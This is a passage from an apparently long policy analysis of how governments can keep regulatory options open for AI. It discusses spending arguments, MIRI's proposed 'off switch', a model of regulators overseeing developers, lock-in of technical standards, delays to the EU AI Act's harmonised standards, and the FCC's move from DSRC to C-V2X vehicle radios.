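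Bans on regulation can be just as hard to undo. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed that moratorium because it would have blocked state action before Congress had put anything in its place. ICLE asks Congress to override state laws on the design and training of AI models because it says conflicting laws are costly. The cost may be real, but ICLE's own reasoning about irreversible commitments counts against a broad override as well as a broad mandate.

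The burden of reporting depends on who has to report and how often. Winter and Bullock describe the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 as about five companies each sending an email every few months. That leaves out the work of preparing the reports, and even companies that accepted the general idea asked for changes to the nature and frequency of the reports. The Texas bill would have required developers and users of many systems to write risk reports and impact assessments and to update them after every substantial modification, which for a leading language model can mean almost every month. Rinehart is right to call that heavy. Neither side measured the cost of a reporting duty limited to a handful of developers.

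Rinehart's objection applies much more clearly to statutes and new regulatory bodies than to laboratories or data collection. He looks favourably on a Virginia bill that would let state lawyers set up programmes against AI fraud, and on another that would require labels on AI-generated content. If the worry is existential risk, he writes, "detection is more important than prevention". Detecting problems before an accident requires skilled staff and access to models. ICLE wants agencies to observe how developers test systems and what failures occur in practice. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the government should be able to compel companies to cooperate, and whether existing agencies can do the work.

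### Is almost any spending justified?

Winter and Bullock write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being a waste and a 5% chance of helping the world through the most important invention in history repays its cost a thousand times over on average. The wording Clark (2026) quoted in *Import AI 456* in May is milder, with "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited".

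A small chance of preventing enormous harm can justify a measure if the worst it can do is waste money. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and has a 5% chance of preventing £10 billion of harm. Its average benefit is £500 million, so the price hardly matters. But enormous stakes also magnify the harm a bad measure can do. If the same measure also has a 6% chance of causing £10 billion of harm, perhaps because thieves steal the agency's file on how to defeat each model's safeguards, the average result is a loss of £100 million, even if the measure is free.

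Winter and Bullock restrict the claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. The claim depends almost entirely on that condition, and a large budget does not help meet it. They use similar reasoning against the precautionary principle, which would forbid anything with a small chance of unlimited catastrophe. They reply that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, so a tiny probability of a vast loss is not enough reason to forbid it. By the same standard, spending levels cannot be set on the basis of a tiny probability of a vast gain alone.

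Competing uses of the money weaken the claim further. If another £10 million measure has a 20% chance of preventing the same harm, it is worth four times as much, and a government that can carry out only one should choose it. Borrowing can ease a shortage of money, but it does little to increase the supply of people who can test advanced models or the number of AI bills that Congress will pass in a year. Winter and Bullock themselves report that private salaries can exceed government ones by orders of magnitude.

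The remaining argument is that governments should spend much more than they do now. Britain gives its institute roughly ten times what the American centre receives, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They may well be right, but to show it they would need to estimate what the next £10 million would achieve.

### Resilience as a rival use of the money

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, propose one such rival in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They want governments to invest in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, that means paying people to find and report flaws, and helping hospitals, schools, power grids and small agencies defend themselves. For biological attacks, it includes better screening of orders for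 synthetic biological material.

They contrast this with extraordinary intervention, which they place on a spectrum. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, or uses emergency powers to bypass the normal process of government. Each of these features means the intervention needs a stronger justification. Blocking the release of a model could have all three.

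Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that blocking releases gains little time. They estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, so controls would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. They prefer the approach defenders took with earlier tools for finding software flaws. Some of these already searched at a scale far beyond any human, and because they were free, defenders could use them to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time on the early internet, when teenagers brought down major websites.

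Resilience is attractive under option theory because the spending is unlikely to be wasted. A hospital with better defences is safer whichever company builds the next model and whichever test method becomes standard. The case for resilience is weaker for loss of control over an AI system, because the essay deals mainly with people who misuse AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's approach also needs a capable state. They would have the government fund defences, coordinate agencies, build early-warning systems and pass information quickly to the people at risk. Warnings about what new models can do have to come from people who have tested them. Kapoor and Narayanan also think people who disagree about AI risk can agree on transparency and auditing requirements, so their proposals overlap with much of Winter and Bullock's list. The two approaches still compete for budgets, because a specialist employed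 to test models for the government can't spend that time repairing a hospital's network.

### Capacity in the wrong hands

A government that can regulate easily may regulate too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies should supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information, hire staff and test models are not well suited to serious abuse. Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports all their recommendations, doubts the second claim. He observes that a sufficiently motivated government tends to use a power far more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

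Recent American history gives him some support. Officials based the 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act, and some conservatives objected that this was the wrong legal basis. Winter and Bullock also describe how the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. They conclude that governments should not receive broader emergency powers, so they left such powers off their list. They also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But the episode also suggests that powers listed as harmless could later be used to do harm.

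Flexible powers can weaken democratic control even if nobody abuses them. An agency can revise a rule quickly by skipping public consultation, but the public then loses its chance to comment. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off but argue that an unprepared government might respond to an emergency by taking over AI development in secret, which would be much less democratic. This is a fair reply if such an emergency is likely. If it is unlikely, the public would certainly lose consultation in return for a remote benefit, so flexibility is easier to justify for technical definitions than for decisions about what companies may do.

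Some would leave most oversight to private bodies. Gillian Hadfield and Clark propose that government-licensed private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. The AI policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a similar arrangement. Winter and Bullock welcome these ideas but point out that both depend on a competent public office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. A voluntary association of companies also cannot force a member to follow its standards. Private governance could therefore reduce the number of public staff, but the remaining office would need enough expertise to recognise a poor auditor.

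### Binding limits now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers preserving options too weak a goal. The *Summary* (2026) of its governance research concludes that only a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI would be a sufficient response, because the present course will probably end in human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) distinguishes catastrophes that humanity could probably survive, such as wars or engineered pandemics, from a permanent loss of human control. If that irreversible loss is likely, almost no amount of additional information would justify waiting.

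Yet MIRI's fallback is itself an option. If governments will not agree to a halt, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects and verify that they have stopped. MIRI says this could take years, so the work should begin before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary. Winter and Bullock make the same assumption about lead times. MIRI adds that the option may expire, because controlling advanced chips is promising while their supply chain is fragile and will become less so if the chain expands before controls are in place. In investment theory, too, an investor should require less before acting on an opportunity that might vanish.

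Winter and Bullock oppose a halt because, they argue, authoritarian states would probably continue the research and society would lose the benefits. They also think a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future, and that people who want one should support capacity-building in the meantime. This last point is partly persuasive, but an off switch needs international inspection and control of chips, which most of their measures would not provide.

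Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also calls for binding rules, but by different reasoning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he describes transparency laws as the right choice for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed statute would probably have missed the important ones. He now says measures that keep options open "are not enough", because Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had become definite enough to regulate. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to have the power to block the release of any model that fails.

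An option is supposed to end this way, with new information and a decision to act on it. Amodei's company would have to obey the rules, but it might also gain from them if smaller rivals found compliance harder, so someone without that interest should check his judgement that the moment has come. His plan also needs testers who are already competent, whether in a public agency or in government-authorised private bodies.

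### When the developer learns first

Waiting has a weakness when the people who learn from it are not the people who bear the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, modelled a regulator who knows less than the developer it oversees. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at the start neither side knows which. The developer decides how far to take it and learns privately along the way. Nobody can reverse the development, because people who have learnt to build something still know how. At any level of confidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people would suffer part of the harm.

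The regulator can tax development, but it does not know what the developer will learn or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst case across every possible pattern of learning, and prove that a fixed charge combined with a hard limit achieves it. Below the limit, further development carries no extra tax, so the developer can respond to bad news, and whenever it chooses to stop, the regulator would also want it to stop. At the limit, the developer must stop whatever it believes. This will sometimes halt a technology that both sides have good reason to continue. The regulator accepts that loss because it cannot tell a developer with strong grounds for confidence from one with barely enough to carry on.

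An example with invented numbers shows what happens without a limit on development. Each unit of development brings a benefit of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. In the harmful case, society also suffers an extra loss of 0.01 times the square of the number of units. A developer who is 51% confident that the technology is good gains 0.02 per unit on average, so it develops as much as it can. With the extra loss included, society's average result is −0.29 at 10 units, −47 at 100 and −4,880 at 1,000. If both sides start at 51%, the limit under Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula is about 4 units. With that limit, society at worst breaks even on average, before counting the tax.

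Learning is most damaging when the only news that can arrive is bad, such as an accident. While none arrives, the developer grows slightly more confident, just enough to continue. This pattern naturally fits pandemics and market crashes, where harm comes rarely and all at once. A tax that rises in proportion to development does not prevent this pattern, but one that rises steeply enough can.

This counts against Rinehart's advice to see where problems arise. If they arise as rare disasters, a quiet period gives the regulator little information but encourages the developer to continue. It also counts against a version of *Radical Optionality* that builds laboratories but postpones every limit, because observation alone does not cap the loss. But Koh and Sanguanmoo find that public expertise is valuable when the regulator also learns, because the best limit then changes with the regulator's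 beliefs. The regulator can let development continue when it has evidence of safety and stop it earlier when it has evidence of danger.

The result depends on judging policies by their worst case. A regulator with good reason to expect plenty of early warnings could do better with a looser policy. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the risk that a limit would drive the work abroad, which Winter and Bullock fear. The regulator must be able to measure development and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computation used in training as a possible measure for AI, but a government could use it only if it knew who was training what.

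## How technical standards settle, and what happens to laws that depend on them

In the worked example, two test methods competed, each with a 50% chance of winning whatever the invented agency did, and the agency learned the winner after a year. But real standards settle through the choices of the people who use them, and a government laboratory may be one of the first and largest users.

### How a small lead grows

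The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. A test method could have this property because each laboratory that uses it finds faults for the developers to fix, more evaluators learn it, and new users can compare their scores with more published results. The next laboratory is then more likely to choose the same method.

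In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur gave a numerical illustration. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. People choose one after another, and each takes whichever is worth more at that moment. Everyone therefore picks A, and B stays at 4. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, but B would be worth 19 if the same 50 people had chosen it, so individually sensible choices have left the group with the worse technology.

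Anyone who knew those numbers could predict the outcome, but in Arthur's main model it depends on chance. Two equally common types of adopter, one that prefers A and one that prefers B, arrive in random order. Suppose each type values its favourite at 5 more than the alternative, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. While the technologies are roughly level, people follow their own preferences. If A happens to get six adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and B gains no more users. With these numbers, one technology locks in after 36 adoptions on average, and each is equally likely to win.

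A public buyer can shift those odds cheaply. If a government places three orders for A before anyone else buys, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, and with six orders A is certain to win.

### Waiting for each other, or rushing

Adopters in Arthur's model look only at what others have already done. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner added expectations about what others will do next, and asked whether users can remain stuck with an old standard when all of them would prefer a new one.

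The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Two laboratories share an old test method and could switch to a better one. The first number in each cell is laboratory A's gain, and the second is laboratory B's.

| | B keeps the old method | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old method** | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| **A switches** | 1, 3 | 7, 7 |

The two laboratories do best if both switch. But a laboratory that switches alone pays for the change and can no longer compare its results with anyone else's, so its payoff is only 1. Neither will switch if each expects the other to stay.

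Farrell and Saloner showed that this trap disappears if the users have identical preferences, know that they do, and can move in turn. Laboratory A can then switch first, confident that B will follow because 7 is better than 3. But if A is unsure what B wants and sees only a 40% chance that B would follow, switching first is worth 3.4 on average, less than the 4 it has now. If B makes the same calculation about A, both wait even though both want to switch. Economists call this excess inertia.

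Talking helps when both users want to change standards, because each can say so. This is a decent argument for the international network of testing bodies, even before it agrees on any method. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make inertia worse when interests conflict, because a user who would lose from the change can announce its opposition and discourage the other from switching.

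Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) describes the opposite failure, in a model where users arrive over time. Suppose ten laboratories already use an old method and five new ones are about to choose. Each newcomer would gain 2 more from a new method than from the old one, a total gain of 10. Each existing laboratory would lose 3, because new results would no longer be comparable with its own, a total loss of 30. The newcomers will choose the new method anyway, since they don't bear that loss. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. They also found that merely announcing a future product can decide which product wins, because some users wait for it instead of buying the existing one.

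### Reactors, keyboards and the dispute over lock-in

The best-known case of a government tipping such a contest is nuclear power. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Robin Cowan, 1990) traces how light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the reaction, came to dominate the world market. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and Hyman Rickover's naval programme developed a light-water one. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team adapted a naval design. The station began producing electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

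Manufacturers and engineers had years of experience with light-water reactors by the time rival designs were ready for the market. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at fixed prices to win orders, and American support helped spread the design to Europe. France abandoned its own gas-cooled reactors for light water in 1969. Cowan reported that many engineers thought other designs were better suited to power stations, but nobody built those designs in comparable numbers, so we can't know how good they would have become.

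Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that economists tell too many stories of lock-in with too little evidence. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined the claim that typists are stuck with QWERTY although August Dvorak's layout is faster. Much of the evidence for that claim came from a poorly controlled wartime US Navy experiment that Dvorak probably helped to run. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his layout. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that lock-in counts as a failure only if somebody at the time could have known of a better choice and switched to it at a reasonable cost.

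By that test, the reactor case is a doubtful example of failure. The Navy had good reasons for its choice, and nobody in the early 1950s knew which design would produce the cheapest electricity in 1980. But most of Cowan's history of the orders still holds. Early public demand gave one design its lead, whether or not it was the worst candidate.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its first users, which helps good standards displace entrenched ones. This is less reassuring for AI testing, because Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is free and open source, and a rival method might have no owner who would profit from paying laboratories to switch.

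A public body that builds early therefore helps to choose the standard, and so creates some of the uncertainty it faces. In the worked example, a full facility built at once was worth 18.2 because its method had an even chance of winning. If building it raised that chance to 75%, it would be worth 40.9, which is a reason to build if only the agency's own budget matters. But the calculation values a matching facility at 180 whichever method wins, so it ignores any difference in quality between the methods. If the agency's early order makes the poorer method win, everyone else gets worse tests, even though the agency avoids a stranded investment.

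### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

European law gives companies an additional reason to follow certain technical standards, because doing so brings a legal benefit. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act lacks the technical detail an engineer would need to check that a product complies.

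That detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission asks two private bodies to write them, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the law after they publish it. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it then gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it has to justify its method.

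In terms of the two-laboratory example, the presumption raises the reward for switching and helps each company predict what the others will do. This works well against excess inertia, but it also makes a poor standard harder to replace, because companies that leave it give up legal protection. While the standard is still being developed, companies have a reason to delay investing in any existing method, like the buyers in Farrell and Saloner's model who wait for an announced product. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies did so.

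### Why the European standards ran late

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision replaced the first request with one that matched the Act's final text. The new request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision.

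The deadline was unrealistic. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards bodies expected some editing, consultation and voting to continue into 2026. They also missed the August date.

The committee's secretariat explained the problem to national officials in a presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, representatives from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The committee also could not simply copy international standards, because the Commission had told it to use them only where they were compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and duties. A bigger staff could have sped up the paperwork, but it probably would not have settled the disagreements over substance any faster.

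In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the bodies could publish a draft without a formal vote if it did well in public consultation, leaving any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

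Publishing first and correcting later is a kind of staged build, and it is reasonable as long as the second version can differ from the first. By the time the second version is published, companies may have trained staff, written manuals and bought audits based on the first. Arthur's model suggests that the early version will have an advantage unrelated to its quality.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to list it became applicable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers quality management, or how a provider organises responsibilities, documentation and control throughout a system's life. A company can follow it perfectly and still not know how to measure whether its product is accurate enough, so the claim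 in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is too strong. The management standard may have come first because people can agree on who signs a document without agreeing on a test.

The others were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The cybersecurity draft went out for consultation in May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* (2026). Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), kept its consultation on the risk management draft open until 11 November. That left seven weeks to deal with the comments and publish before the end of the year, and the Commission would still have to assess the result. The Commission's request is due to expire on 28 February 2027.

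### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, whether or not standards were ready. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support (FoxxeLabs, *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*).

The proposal also required the duties to begin by 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, even if the support was still missing. Parliament and the national governments kept those dates but dropped the condition. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

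| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Commission's version, the duties could have begun earlier if the support was ready, so companies would have known the latest possible start date but not the actual one. It would also have given the drafting committee's members, many of whom work for companies the law would bind, some power over how early the law began. Fixed dates remove both problems but rule out an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in late 2027, as they did in 2026, whether to postpone the duties, and companies have seen that they chose to postpone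 last time.

Late standards were only one cause of the delay. In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council also blamed slow progress in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking products. Common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards, were late as well.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the new dates solve little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". That describes the dates fairly, since the main duties survive, but the extra time is useful if the committee uses it to finish the standards. The EU will learn by the end of 2027 whether the 16-month extension was long enough.

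Delaying the duties by 16 months exempts some systems for longer than that, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many AI products change too often for the exemption to last, but it gives providers a reason to avoid any change that a regulator would call significant.

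The delay has also drawn attention to who writes the standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency around their development, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The case for letting outsiders see how a committee decides grows stronger as a law relies more on that committee. But openness may further delay the committee's work, which is already more than a year late.

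### American guidance without a legal deadline

The United States has no general federal law that depends on forthcoming AI standards. NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance. The best known is its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models, works with companies through voluntary agreements.

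In January 2026 the centre published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards. Neither document created a duty for AI developers, so NIST could publish early, admit what it did not know and revise the text without asking a legislature to change a deadline. This suits a field in which the consensus is preliminary, as NIST said of the international network's guidance.

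Voluntary guidance can still become entrenched when a law rewards companies for following it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own review and substantially follow NIST's framework. Companies that want this protection therefore have a reason to adopt the framework even if they would prefer another. The effect resembles Europe's presumption of conformity, though it is weaker and covers only one state.

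Federal policy has also begun to rely on unfinished standards. The six companies that promised to hire auditors are due to do so before the standards for their internal controls exist. If those standards are late, the auditors would have to choose their own criteria, and their choices might then shape the official ones. A delay would not suspend any legal duty, because the promises are voluntary.

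### What each approach loses when standards are late

While the duties are postponed, Europe goes without the legal protection they would provide. The delay also penalises firms that spent money to be ready by the original date of August 2026. They gained no legal advantage over competitors that did nothing, although the preparation may have been useful in itself. If companies expect another postponement, fewer will prepare for December 2027, and legislators will then hear that industry is not ready. This could happen even if the standards bodies deliver everything on time.

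A late standard does less damage under the American approach, mainly because that approach benefits less from standards even when they arrive on time. NIST keeps improving its guidance as the field changes, but developers can ignore it or follow only the parts they find convenient. Companies can also use different methods for years without settling on one, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. A regulator would then find it hard to compare their results, and this problem is less visible than a missed statutory deadline.

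Which loss is larger depends on how much harm the duties would have prevented, and nobody has measured that for either side. As with Rinehart's case for waiting, the loss is probably moderate where other laws already apply, as they do to discrimination in hiring. Where no other law applies, guidance that a developer can ignore is a poor substitute for a duty, even a duty with vague technical content.

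The EU's treatment of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, suggests that a law need not wait for its standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models, according to the European Parliament briefing, but their providers' duties had taken effect on schedule in August 2025. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity, so companies have less certainty than a harmonised standard would offer.

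The Digital Omnibus similarly separated rules from capacity. It postponed the high-risk duties but gave the EU's AI Office power to order access to the AI systems it supervises, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. The office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day an operator refuses an inspection. Officials can learn how to use those powers before anyone agrees on a test for accuracy.

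## The vehicle radio dispute: DSRC and cellular V2X, 1999 to 2026

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use in the United States, set aside a band of frequencies so that vehicles could warn each other of crashes. Its rules for the band required a technology called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), and state road agencies bought DSRC equipment. In 2020 the FCC gave most of the band to Wi-Fi and chose an incompatible technology, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), for the rest. DSRC, which never reached many ordinary drivers, is due to end on 14 December 2026.

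### What the radios do

A DSRC radio in a car broadcasts the car's position, speed and direction several times a second. A computer in a nearby car compares these messages with its own car's movements and warns the driver if a collision is likely. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated the benefits from just two kinds of warning, one for drivers about to cross another vehicle's path at a junction and one for drivers turning left in front of oncoming traffic. Radio helps most when something, such as a building, blocks a camera's view of the other car. Road agencies can also put radios on traffic lights and roadside poles.

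A warning is possible only if both vehicles have a radio, so the first person to buy one gains almost nothing. The table uses NHTSA's projection of how radios would spread if the law required them in new vehicles, as reproduced in *DSRC vs. Waiting for C-V2V* (McGurrin, 2017). The last column assumes that vehicles meet at random.

| Year of the mandate | Vehicles with a radio | Chance that two vehicles both have one |
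|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 31% |
| 20 | 90.8% | 82% |

Even these figures make the early years look better than they would have been, because the mandate would have required radios but not the software that produces warnings. NHTSA expected carmakers to add the software voluntarily, with no new vehicles having it in the first year, 40% in the fifth and all by the eighth.

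DSRC is a form of Wi-Fi adapted for fast-moving vehicles, which communicate directly without a router. C-V2X adapts mobile phone technology for the same purpose, and its radios can also communicate directly, without a phone mast. The two technologies encode signals and share channels differently. A DSRC radio listens and transmits when the channel seems free, whereas C-V2X radios keep a common clock and reserve time slots. A car using one technology therefore can't read a warning from a car using the other, even on the same frequency. If half of all vehicles had DSRC and half had C-V2X, only half of encounters between vehicles could produce a warning, even though every vehicle would have a radio.

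### Preparing for DSRC, 1999 to 2017

The 1999 reservation set aside 75 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum near 5.9 gigahertz for a vehicle safety service that nobody had yet built, so it was itself a kind of real option. Holding the spectrum sacrificed little while few others wanted it, but the sacrifice grew as households came to depend on Wi-Fi, which could have used the same frequencies.

DSRC developed slowly. The FCC's rules cite a version of the Wi-Fi standard from 2010, eleven years after the agency reserved the spectrum. Researchers and road agencies then tested the equipment in thousands of vehicles. By 2017 one American model, the Cadillac CTS, included it as a standard feature.

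NHTSA proposed a mandate in December 2016 and formally published the proposal the following month. Carmakers would have had two model years to prepare after the final rule, and then three years to raise the share of new vehicles with a radio from 50% to 100%. NHTSA assumed that this three-year period would begin in 2021. By the end of 2017, McGurrin considered that date unrealistic because the final rule was already late. NHTSA eventually dropped the proposal.

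Engineers completed the first C-V2X standard in September 2016, three months before NHTSA proposed to require DSRC, and the chip maker Qualcomm announced a C-V2X chipset a year later. In Farrell and Saloner's model, announcing a new product can persuade buyers to wait, and C-V2X gave carmakers reluctant to pay for DSRC a respectable reason to wait.

By 2020 about 15,000 American vehicles had DSRC radios, out of roughly 240 million cars and light trucks. If they had been spread evenly across the country, the chance that two vehicles meeting at a junction both had a radio would have been about one in 260 million. The chance was higher in the few places that held trials, but nearly all drivers got no benefit from the system.

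### The FCC divides the band

In December 2019 the FCC proposed to divide the band, and in November 2020 it adopted the plan. It opened the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices, at first for indoor use only. It kept the upper 30 MHz for vehicle safety, where C-V2X would replace DSRC.

In its order, as published in the Federal Register (2021), the FCC said it had heard promises about DSRC for years "with no discernable change in the marketplace". It also said that the pandemic had made home internet connections more important, and that much existing Wi-Fi equipment could use the new frequencies after a software update. The FCC judged C-V2X to have better range, reliability and resistance to interference than DSRC. It expected C-V2X to be cheaper to deploy because it could use mobile phone networks and because new cars already had related chips.

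The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, objected because it wanted all 75 MHz to stay reserved for vehicle safety. State transport departments and others asked the FCC to test both technologies jointly with the department before deciding, but the FCC refused because it thought further delay would not serve the public. The commission was choosing a single national technology for a safety system, and the companies selling the chips disagreed about which performed better. A few months of joint testing would have added little to the 21 years that had already passed. But tests could not have settled the dispute over Wi-Fi, which was about how much spectrum to reserve for a largely unused service.

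The Intelligent Transportation Society of America and the association of state highway officials went to court to recover the lower 45 MHz. A federal appeals court rejected all their arguments in 2022. DSRC users had to leave those frequencies by July of that year.

The rules for the upper 30 MHz still required DSRC, so anyone using C-V2X needed a waiver. FCC staff granted the first group of waivers in April 2023. They reasoned that insisting on the old rules would "further entrench" a technology the commission had decided to replace, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023). The waivers allowed C-V2X in only 20 MHz, at limited power, on condition that users later complied with the final rules. This first stage was well designed because the provisional limits turned out to be at least as strict as the final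 ones, so the FCC could let approved equipment stay in use.

The FCC issued the final rules in November 2024 in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024). They gave DSRC users two years to convert or stop. A trade group had suggested keeping 10 MHz for DSRC during those two years, but the FCC refused because many existing devices would have needed modification for a temporary arrangement. The Institute of Transportation Engineers wanted the timetable to depend mainly on how C-V2X testing and deployment progressed, but the FCC chose a fixed date.

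That date still appears to stand. In February 2025 the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) confirmed that officials would delete all DSRC roadside units from licences on 14 December 2026. The commission next meets three days later, and its agenda has no item on vehicle radios, according to the law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026). FCC staff could grant more time without a vote, as they did in 2025 for licensees that had missed a paperwork deadline, but there was no sign of an extension by the start of December.

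There was little DSRC equipment to shut down. In early 2025 the band had 124 active licensees, and 82 of them had failed to certify that they had left the lower 45 MHz. FCC staff thought it likely that many of the 82 either had no registered roadside units in those frequencies or had left without reporting it. The FCC notice described DSRC deployment over the previous two decades as "extremely sparse".

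### Who paid for the change

The FCC estimated that its plan would bring $17.2 billion in benefits between 2022 and 2025, but it never settled on a cost for relocating vehicle services. Public comments and a Department of Transportation analysis suggested $500 million, which the commission thought was probably too high. Even at that cost, the estimated benefits were 34 times larger, so the disagreement over cost could not have changed the FCC's conclusion, though it mattered much more to the agencies that would have to pay.

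A larger problem is that the FCC counted the cost of the transition but did not estimate how many crashes vehicle services in the lost 45 MHz might have prevented. It had concluded that 30 MHz was enough for basic safety messages and that more advanced services were too uncertain or remote to justify keeping the rest, and it repeated this in the Federal Register (2024). The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned that some of those services would probably be lost, including messages that let vehicles coordinate their movements. Utah's transport department and the University of Michigan's transport researchers also disputed that 30 MHz was enough.

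Opening part of the band to Wi-Fi is close to permanent, because nobody can easily clear millions of home routers from a frequency, so uncertainty alone was a poor reason to do it. The FCC's better argument was that after 20 years there was little evidence that carmakers would ever use the whole band, and Wi-Fi users could not use the rest while it stayed reserved.

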